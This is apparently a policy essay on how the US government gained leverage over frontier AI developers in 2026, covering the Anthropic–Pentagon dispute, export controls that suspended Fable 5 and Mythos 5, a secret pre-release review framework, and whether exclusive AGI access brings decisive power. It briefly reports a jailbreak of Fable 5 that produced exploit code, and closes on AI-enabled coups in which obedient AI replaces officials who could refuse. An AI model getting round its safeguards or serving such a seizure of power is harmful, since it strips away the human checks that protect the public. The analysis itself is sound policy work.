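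Michael had a strong interest in saying that the switch had gone well. An anonymous official in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was less impressed. The official reported needing four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Much of that difference came from features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

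In June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that is meant to prevent a repeat. It requires agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum also directs agencies to drop companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. The ban on switching systems off would have changed little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic couldn't switch off anyway, but it matters more for models that the seller runs on its own machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes control of a deployed system, which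 this clause addresses, from the original dispute over what the system may lawfully do.

Other parts of the government had meanwhile gone back to Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model with strong cyberattack capabilities, before letting anyone outside the company use it. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that the White House realized it needed the company the Pentagon was fighting. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates first, and that other agencies then seek exceptions.

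Europe has no general rule to settle such a dispute either. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for defense, so a European laboratory that objected to a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Hosting the data center

OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help foreign governments build data centers and offer their citizens versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. Its first project was Stargate UAE. Under the plan announced that month, G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, would build a data center for OpenAI and Oracle to run. At full size it would draw one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain announced a 500-megawatt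 project with xAI in November 2025. The US Commerce Department, which had to approve the chips, that month authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

The host country gets computing capacity on its own soil, which can make services faster and let hospitals or ministries keep sensitive data inside the country, but it doesn't get the model weights. OpenAI may have to put a copy of a model in Abu Dhabi to serve users from there, but its security policy for these partnerships relies on encryption and hardware protections. Nobody may access its models or information systems without its direct approval. OpenAI also reviews each new model before deploying it and warns that some may be too risky for certain locations, so the host can't count on getting the newest one. In return for the capacity, partner countries commit to investing in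 Stargate, OpenAI's data center program in the United States.

The host country also gets no veto over OpenAI's other customers or over what the company's next model will do, and the US government has more say than it does. In June 2026, a US order made Anthropic suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. A local data center would not have helped them if the company running it still had to obey the order.

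### A share of the profits, or a say in control

On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to make Americans "a partnership in this revolution." Days earlier, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had called for partial public ownership. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) treats Trump's remark as an endorsement of Sanders's populist argument. Reports of talks over a stake in OpenAI had appeared by the next day, but in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, Chen (2026) cautioned that the details were not final.

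On July 2, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early and links them to rising political pressure on OpenAI. Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public.

A 5% stake would entitle the government to 5% of whatever OpenAI paid out to shareholders, and to a profit if it sold the shares for more than it had paid. The stake might give it no power over the company. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no seat on the board and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. In June 2025, it took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters,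 but brings in no profits. Ownership and control are also separate at OpenAI. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation appoints the board.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that a stake in the profits would also give the government a conflict of interest. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the government's 5% stake would lose $5 billion. That is small beside a federal budget of several trillion dollars, but it would be awkward for officials who had promised the public a windfall. If the government owned part of only OpenAI, it would also be tempted to favor the company, since every contract that went to OpenAI instead of a competitor would raise the value of the government's shares. Trump's idea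 of taking stakes in several companies would reduce that favoritism but leave the government with an interest in the whole industry's profits.

### Who gains leverage

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors and other customers would leave. The government's greatest leverage over Anthropic therefore came from its power over the company's other customers, a power no ordinary buyer has. Lin's ruling took some of that power away, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gave the Pentagon a legal basis for using part of it again.

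Competition among the sellers also helped the Pentagon. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept the limits, force the companies to supply him, or do without the best American models. But each company could win business by accepting terms that another had refused, much as a government in the auction model gains by breaking a pact not to pay. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, while OpenAI signed with the Pentagon.

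Anthropic won back some leverage because agencies wanted its Mythos model and couldn't easily find an equivalent elsewhere. Such leverage lasts only as long as the company's technical lead. It also worked better on agencies that needed Mythos than on the Pentagon, which had already begun to switch suppliers.

The host government in the Gulf may gain leverage over the AI company once the data center is running. Companies that build mines or oil wells abroad often find that the host demands better terms after they have spent the money, because they can't move what they built. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. A Gulf host could threaten to cut the power or seize the chips, a danger Aschenbrenner warned of. But chips and models age much faster than mines, and the host would need Washington's permission and a willing company to replace them. In the near term, the US government probably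 has the most leverage, since both the host and the company depend on its export licenses. The host would gain leverage if OpenAI moved so much of its computing to the Gulf that it couldn't serve its customers without it.

If Washington took a 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms as its stake in Intel, it would gain little power that it doesn't already have. The stake could do more for OpenAI, because it would give officials a financial reason to protect the company they are supposed to regulate. A golden share with a veto over the release of a model or its sale abroad would give the government far more control, even if it paid no dividends.

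## Government control over who may use the strongest models

In 2026 the US government gained much of the veto power over AI companies' releases that a golden share would give it, without buying any shares. It was already a customer for the strongest models. It then asked the developers, and in one case ordered them, to keep other people from using those models. A government that has a model and can decide who else gets it has nearly exclusive access, and the developer bears most of the cost through lost sales.

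### From objections to a voluntary preview

Anthropic was the first to restrict access to Claude Mythos. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it let only about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise the number to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more organizations without slowing the service for federal users such as the National Security Agency (NSA). The second concern is more a large customer's complaint than a security argument. The opposition did not stop the expansion for long, and by early June about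 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed that design. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyberattack skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the government helps choose, and later to the public.

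The scheme is voluntary on paper, and under Section 3(c) nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed a statute to impose preclearance lawfully, and that the order relied on none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department did use a statute.

### The letter that switched off two models

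On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a license to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, republished by News Times (2026), Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

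American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The letter therefore covered a French engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as a ministry in Paris. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

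In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about his authority to restrict two models. They understood that he had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a license without publishing a rule for everyone. They cited a provision on technology that could serve a foreign military's intelligence work. They asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology, and whether other models could do the same things as the two it had restricted.

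The government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards, a "jailbreak." They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It ran the same test on weaker models, and every one it tried could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the foreigners barred from Fable 5 could already do the same work with a Chinese model.

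Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government has published nothing to rebut its assessment. Officials may have worried less about this jailbreak than about a broader one in the future. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards would give the general public Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that someone will probably find such a jailbreak eventually. It also points out that a rule against releasing any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything.

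An administration official told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the model locked down for a few weeks while it hardened its own systems. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another concern, that Mythos had gone to a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That could justify checking Mythos's foreign users one by one, but it is a poor reason to take Fable 5 away from everybody.

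### Clearance in stages

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, which he listed in an annex to his letter. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring only the version with fewer safeguards makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than any safeguard. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

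The same day, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 from the public at the government's request and gave it to a small group of partners. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cites The Information. OpenAI's milder public statement said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that officials saw the list. A White House official later denied giving approvals for releases at all, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Even so, OpenAI waited for a signal, which reportedly came on July 8.

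On June 30 Lutnick removed the controls on both Anthropic models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

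| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Glasswing partners | The public | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | More than 100 US institutions | No customers | A small group known to the government |
| July 1 | US institutions, with foreign partners under discussion | The public, worldwide | The same small group |
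| July 8 | As before | The public, worldwide | Cleared for the public |

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. The seller was therefore providing computing power to the government, whereas in the auction model frightened governments pay the seller.

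*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export ban on Anthropic is now an implicit threat behind every "voluntary" request to other developers. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. They are probably right, because it is hard to refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's best product, whatever Section 3(c) provides.

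### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to agree with developers on how the previews would work. They met the deadline but have not published the terms. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes. On August 4 the White House showed the final version to staff from a few companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, but did not let them photograph or scan it. Axios reported in September that these companies were largely working from memory.

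People who attended described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither condition clearly. One source summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean." During the 30-day review, which involves several agencies, the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who opens it. Officials asked for models close to their final form. The framework contains no process for reporting accidents to the public.

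The framework excludes open-weight models, and under one of its clauses, nothing in it may be read as restricting them after release. This exemption may not last, since officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, that outsiders can't establish who has access to the document, which models it covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. When Axios asked in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

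The framework does not seem to be a complete ban, because at least one foreign government body still gets special access. In December, AISI tested two OpenAI models with the safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. It is unclear from the tests whether AISI saw the models before release, or whether the US government had to agree to this.

The framework has not kept the strongest models from the public for long. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of cybersecurity risk. So far the government has used only its power to delay releases and choose who gets access first. How useful that power is depends on what officials may do with a model during the preview. The order allows for limits on the government's use, but these would be in the unpublished framework. Such limits matter because the NSA breaks into foreign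 networks as well as defending American ones, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If the NSA had a new model to itself for a month, it could use the model to look for software flaws that nobody else knows about.

### What the allies lost

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, only for the Commerce letter to withdraw that access days later. On July 1 a European Commission spokesman was again looking forward to talks with Anthropic. In the meantime the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Britain had been closer to the process, since AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it was not exempt from the order, which covered all foreign nationals.

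After June 30, Anthropic resumed its plan to extend Glasswing to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. But the foreign partners now know that a government can end their access in an afternoon by sending a letter, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch."

Other governments asked for a say. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted "trusted partners and strategic partners" to take part in setting the controls, so that all would apply similar standards and none would have standards imposed on it. His country is hosting one of OpenAI's largest data centers, but this evidently hasn't given it a say in the controls. In the last week of June, while the United States was still keeping its best models from them, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure the supply of critical minerals and other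 inputs for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes this as a more transactional kind of alliance, in which a country may be a trusted partner for some purposes and not for others.

Several allies have responded by planning their own models. A group of British companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model." The European Commission proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure that such models need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists more modest projects in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Gulf, and describes full independence as unlikely for any of them. That seems right given how far other countries trail the United States and China. For some years, a national model will probably be a weaker backup in case access to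 the best models is cut off.

### A head start for defenders, and its price

The security argument for gatekeeping is that defenders should get a new model before attackers do, because a model that finds a flaw in widely used software helps defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. If defenders get the model at once and attackers must wait for an open-weight one, defenders have roughly four to seven months to make repairs, based on AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models were behind on cyberattack. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the framework but accepts that it is reasonable to review these models before release, as governments have done for decades with technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

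The head start may be smaller than it looks. A few people in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a discovery. Limiting access to 50 organizations also leaves out most defenders. In April, OpenAI instead offered a less capable cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders. None of the governments or companies involved has published an answer to the empirical question of whether giving a strong model to 50 organizations prevents more attacks than giving a weaker one to thousands.

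Excluding foreigners weakens the security argument further, because countries share software and banks. If a German hospital and an American one run the same program, a flaw that the German hospital finds and reports protects both. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence and does nothing to prepare the United States for an AI-enabled financial crash, which would hit all of them together. The strongest reason for a national list is that foreign partners may leak to China. A government can deal with that by vetting them, as the Commerce Department eventually did with American partners.

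Secrecy is a drawback even for people who accept the need for review. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret assessments. A company could look up the encryption key length or processor speed that required a license, while the government kept its own tests classified. The same could work for AI, but the threshold is hard to choose. Earlier American proposals set it at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A developer knows that amount in advance, but it reveals little about what the model can do. A direct test of hacking skill, as the June order requires, measures the danger itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers such a test a sturdier basis for review for that reason, but a developer can't plan around a test it has never seen. De Mooy would also limit the length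 of the review, let the developer release the model when time runs out, and give the developer a right of appeal.

Without public criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or as a favor. The Center for American Progress warns that the government could give one political party early access before an election, or delay a company whose competitor the president has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But secrecy already favors the largest companies, which make up most of those that have read the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the rules.

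RUSI is also concerned about independent testers, who look for jailbreaks and other faults on behalf of companies and the public. As models grow more sophisticated, these testers need deeper access, such as versions without safeguards, and there is still no agreed standard for how much is enough. A government preview doesn't replace their work if its findings stay secret. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, its own testing body, to stop publishing assessments, according to De Mooy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that federal systems would become a target if they held sensitive details about every leading model.

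The last objection is that gatekeeping drives other countries toward China. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national program builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Washington can't switch off a model that someone has downloaded, and the framework may make Chinese models more appealing because it delays only closed American ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that officials appear to worry less about Chinese competitors than about a few closed American companies dominating AI. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, replied in effect in the same article that the framework was never meant to deal with Chinese models, which Washington could restrict by other means, such as trade blacklists.

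Chinese models attract customers for most office work and programming because they are good and free. They are much less attractive for cybersecurity, the field that prompted the controls. Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the top American models on cyber tasks, so a European bank that loses access to Mythos can't replace it with a Chinese model. Restricting access therefore gives Washington the most leverage over allies in cyber defense, but loses American companies the most sales in ordinary business, where customers can easily switch.

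### Europe's published powers

European law shows that a government can demand to inspect a model under public rules. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A company can read these rules and work out in advance whether they apply to it. RUSI calls this contrast with the American scheme "arguably the heart of the matter," because it objects more to that scheme's secrecy and exclusivity than to official access.

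The AI Office inspects models to check their risks, whereas the June order gives American agencies an early look at models and a part in choosing the next users. Inspection powers would not have given Europe's banks or power companies access to Mythos to defend themselves. They also depend on the developer's cooperation, and RUSI finds that AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it can regulate them. If Washington forbade a company to show a model to foreigners while Brussels demanded to evaluate it, the company would have to break one law or the other. It would probably obey Washington, because its staff, computers and weights are mostly in the United States.

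## From exclusive access to lasting power

A government that gets a new model a month before everyone else has a head start, which normally disappears as the others catch up. Some strategists think AGI would be different, because whoever had it first could use it to pull further ahead until nobody could catch up. Exclusive access is worth almost any price if they are right, but it may be worth only as much as a few months of better software if they are wrong.

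### What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough "to achieve complete world domination." Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) adopts this definition. A state with such an advantage could defeat all other states combined. A state with an ordinary lead can win some wars and drive hard bargains, but other states can still resist it by joining forces, rearming or waiting.

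Very large leads have not always brought lasting power. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only a few dozen bombs for most of that time and was reluctant to use them.

The argument that AGI would do what the bomb did not has five premises:

1. AGI gives its owner a large advantage.
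2. The lead lasts.
3. Rivals can't get the same system.
4. The owner can turn the advantage into power to coerce others.
5. Nobody stops the owner in time.

The conclusion requires all five claims to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%, or about 8% at 60% each. But the claims are not independent, because an AI that made its owner vastly more capable would also help the owner keep the lead, guard the system and fend off attacks. Simply multiplying their probabilities therefore likely understates the danger.

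### How much AGI would give its owner

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth," but leaves AGI almost entirely out of its analysis. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates something close to AGI by comparing economies that use AI as a tool with economies where AI agents do the research themselves. The growth advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, but is much smaller when they make up less.

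The size of the advantage therefore depends on taking people almost entirely out of research. That is hard if AI stays "jagged," which is how Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that are superb at mathematics or programming but weak at judgment and some physical work. The simulation results also depend heavily on how many useful agents a given amount of compute can support, which nobody can know yet for AGI.

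In some fields the advantage can come before AGI. In cyberattack, newer models can already break into better-defended networks than models only a few months older. Of the five premises, the best supported is that the advantage would be large in at least some important fields.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster. A country that gets this AI six months before its rival will do five years' worth of research, at the old pace, before the rival begins to speed up. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), raises the prospect of a similar acceleration, with a century of military science in every decade. Five extra years of weapons research could let a country build a missile that its rival's defenses can't intercept.

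A rival can shorten the lead by stealing the weights. If it copies each new model three months after the leader builds it, the lead equals 30 months of research at the old pace instead of 60. Distillation, or training a model on the leader's model's answers, has a similar but weaker effect, and a laboratory can prevent it by keeping its best research model to itself.

The need for experiments also shrinks the lead. AI researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a model that generates ideas ten times faster still has to wait for chips to run the tests. Suppose a fraction *b* of research time goes to work that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster. Research as a whole then goes 1/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*) times faster. If *b* is one half, research goes only about 1.8 times faster when *s* is 10, and at most twice as fast however large *s* gets.

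| Assumption | Value of the lead, in months of research at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Six-month lead, all research ten times faster | 60 |
| The same, but the rival copies each model after three months | 30 |
| The same, but the rival copies each model after one month | 10 |
| Six-month lead, no copying, half of research time can't speed up | 11 |
| Copying after three months, and half of research time can't speed up | 5 |

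Under the assumptions in the bottom row, the five-year lead shrinks to slightly less than the original six months. But a thief also needs chips to use what it steals. A rival with a perfect copy but only enough chips to go five times faster would fall behind by another five months of old-pace progress every month until it stole again. A shortage of chips shortens the lead if it slows both countries, but lengthens it if it slows only the follower. The second case seems more realistic for now, because Chinese developers have less compute than American ones.

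The best argument that the lead would last is that it could compound. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the first country with AI that automated AI research could gain an expanding lead. A RAND model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have. It shows when these gaps reinforce one another enough to keep the follower behind permanently. For example, a better AI model might earn more money, which would buy more chips to train an even better one.

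The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes much further and puts the winner's period of monopoly at "near infinity." For that to hold, AI would have to keep speeding up its own improvement without hitting the limits in the table, and the loser would have to fail to copy any of it. These assumptions are much stronger than those needed for a lead of some years at the old pace, which is plausible.

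### Keeping the system from everyone else

Governments and companies can keep a model exclusive for a while, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed. They have been less successful at keeping models secure. A few outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Guarding a system perfectly doesn't stop rivals from building their own. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, whose weights anyone can download. These models trail the best American ones by months, so at any moment the leader has exclusive access only to the latest few months of progress.

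Keeping AGI exclusive also conflicts with getting rich from it. To transform the economy with AGI, its owner has to put it into banks, factories and hospitals, where millions of people will use it and some will try to copy it. The owner could guard it better by keeping it in a secret laboratory to design weapons, but would then earn nothing from it. People who fear that one country will suddenly become both far richer and far better armed than the rest are assuming that it can avoid this choice, perhaps by selling access to a weaker version.

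A government could also limit how exclusive the leader's position becomes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests requiring the leading company to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Competitors would then never be much more than a factor of ten behind in effective compute.

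### Turning capability into coercion

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He concludes that owning it would not automatically bring dominance, because the AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than other means could, and this might prove unworkable in some cases.

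Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over what people around the world see and read, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Growth, influence and military capabilities would mostly help the leader. A loss of control might well hurt the leader first, and so might political turmoil if AGI put many of its citizens out of work. People who argue that the winner takes everything usually leave out these risks.

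Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and from the even slower process of people and institutions adapting to use them. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. On this view, a country gains little from a six-month lead in the laboratory if its army and companies need twenty years to start using what it invents.

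The Pentagon's AI platform lacked features that ordinary subscribers had at home, which offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the delay in adoption is shortest in the fields that worry strategists. An AI laboratory can use its own new model for research the same day, and a hacking unit can adopt one without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy, but their argument is much weaker for cyberattack and AI research.

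Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against its weapons. The attacker could never test such a complicated plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade. An article in Lawfare also treats nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, as the most important element of the race.

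Fearon's argument seems strong, but it applies only to invasion and annihilation, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Davidson's route to dominance doesn't require an attack. In a steadily growing world economy, a country six months behind the leader stays the same percentage poorer. If growth keeps accelerating, that percentage rises even if the country stays only six months behind.

Suppose the leader's output doubles in one year, again in the next six months, then in three months, and so on, while its rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader starts with 1.25 times its rival's output. It has twice as much after 18 months, three times as much after 21 months, and five times as much after 22 and a half months. Davidson examines how one country could end up with more than 99% of world output, taking account of trade, the spread of technology and resources from space.

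No real economy could stay on that path for long, because each doubling needs more energy, materials and machines in less time than the last. But a milder version could still leave the follower dependent on the leader for medicines, chips and credit. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter invaders but give it little influence over the rest of the world. A great power that lost the AGI race might end up in a similar, though more comfortable, position. That is well short of "complete world domination", but Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to accept it calmly.

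### Whether rivals would act in time

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China would probably notice if American AI began to improve itself rapidly. If the process took months to years, China could see the trend and respond. A much faster process might catch China by surprise, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. The main exception is a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, which would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

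If a company used its best model only for its own research, however, China and other foreign governments would have to infer the model's abilities from chip purchases, electricity use and spying. CNAS wants the US government to track inputs such as chips and electricity, along with performance thresholds for the best models, because the US could have to judge Chinese models the same way.

Stokes divides the competition into four situations, and his recommendations suit different ones:

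- **Both countries are still pursuing AGI.** Washington should balance long-term bets on AGI against AI that is useful sooner.
- **One is about to get it.** The country behind may try sabotage. Washington should hold an exercise on when and how it would intervene to stop China, an idea that became headlines about bombing data centers, such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).
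- **Only one has it.** If that is China, the United States should be ready to reverse engineer the technology or steal it, although Stokes admits that American intelligence has not organized itself for that kind of theft in decades.
- **Both have it.** Rivalry continues, for instance over whose AI other countries adopt. Washington should offer them systems compatible with democracy that don't restrict their own choices more than necessary.

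Stokes warns that these situations could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That seems likely, given how much definitions of AGI differ. A government waiting for a clear signal to act might never get one, or might act on a false one.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, fear of one could lead a government to attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as itself a danger. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand hostile acts, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

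Even so, rivals that notice in time may fail to stop the leader, and can easily start a war by trying. The fifth premise is weak if it means that rivals would not react, but stronger if it means that their reaction would fail.

### When a few people control the AI

AGI may be more dangerous within states than between them, because a leader who uses it to take power at home doesn't face a foreign nuclear arsenal. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed the help of many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hard-liners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, in part because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

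Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove that check. In one, a head of government openly replaces people with AI that obeys only him. He might begin with clerks and analysts and move on to police and soldiers, citing cost and speed each time. Each replacement removes someone who could leak a plan or disobey an order. Once AI controls enough of the state's force, he can ignore an election or a court ruling, and nobody in the chain of command will refuse to help.

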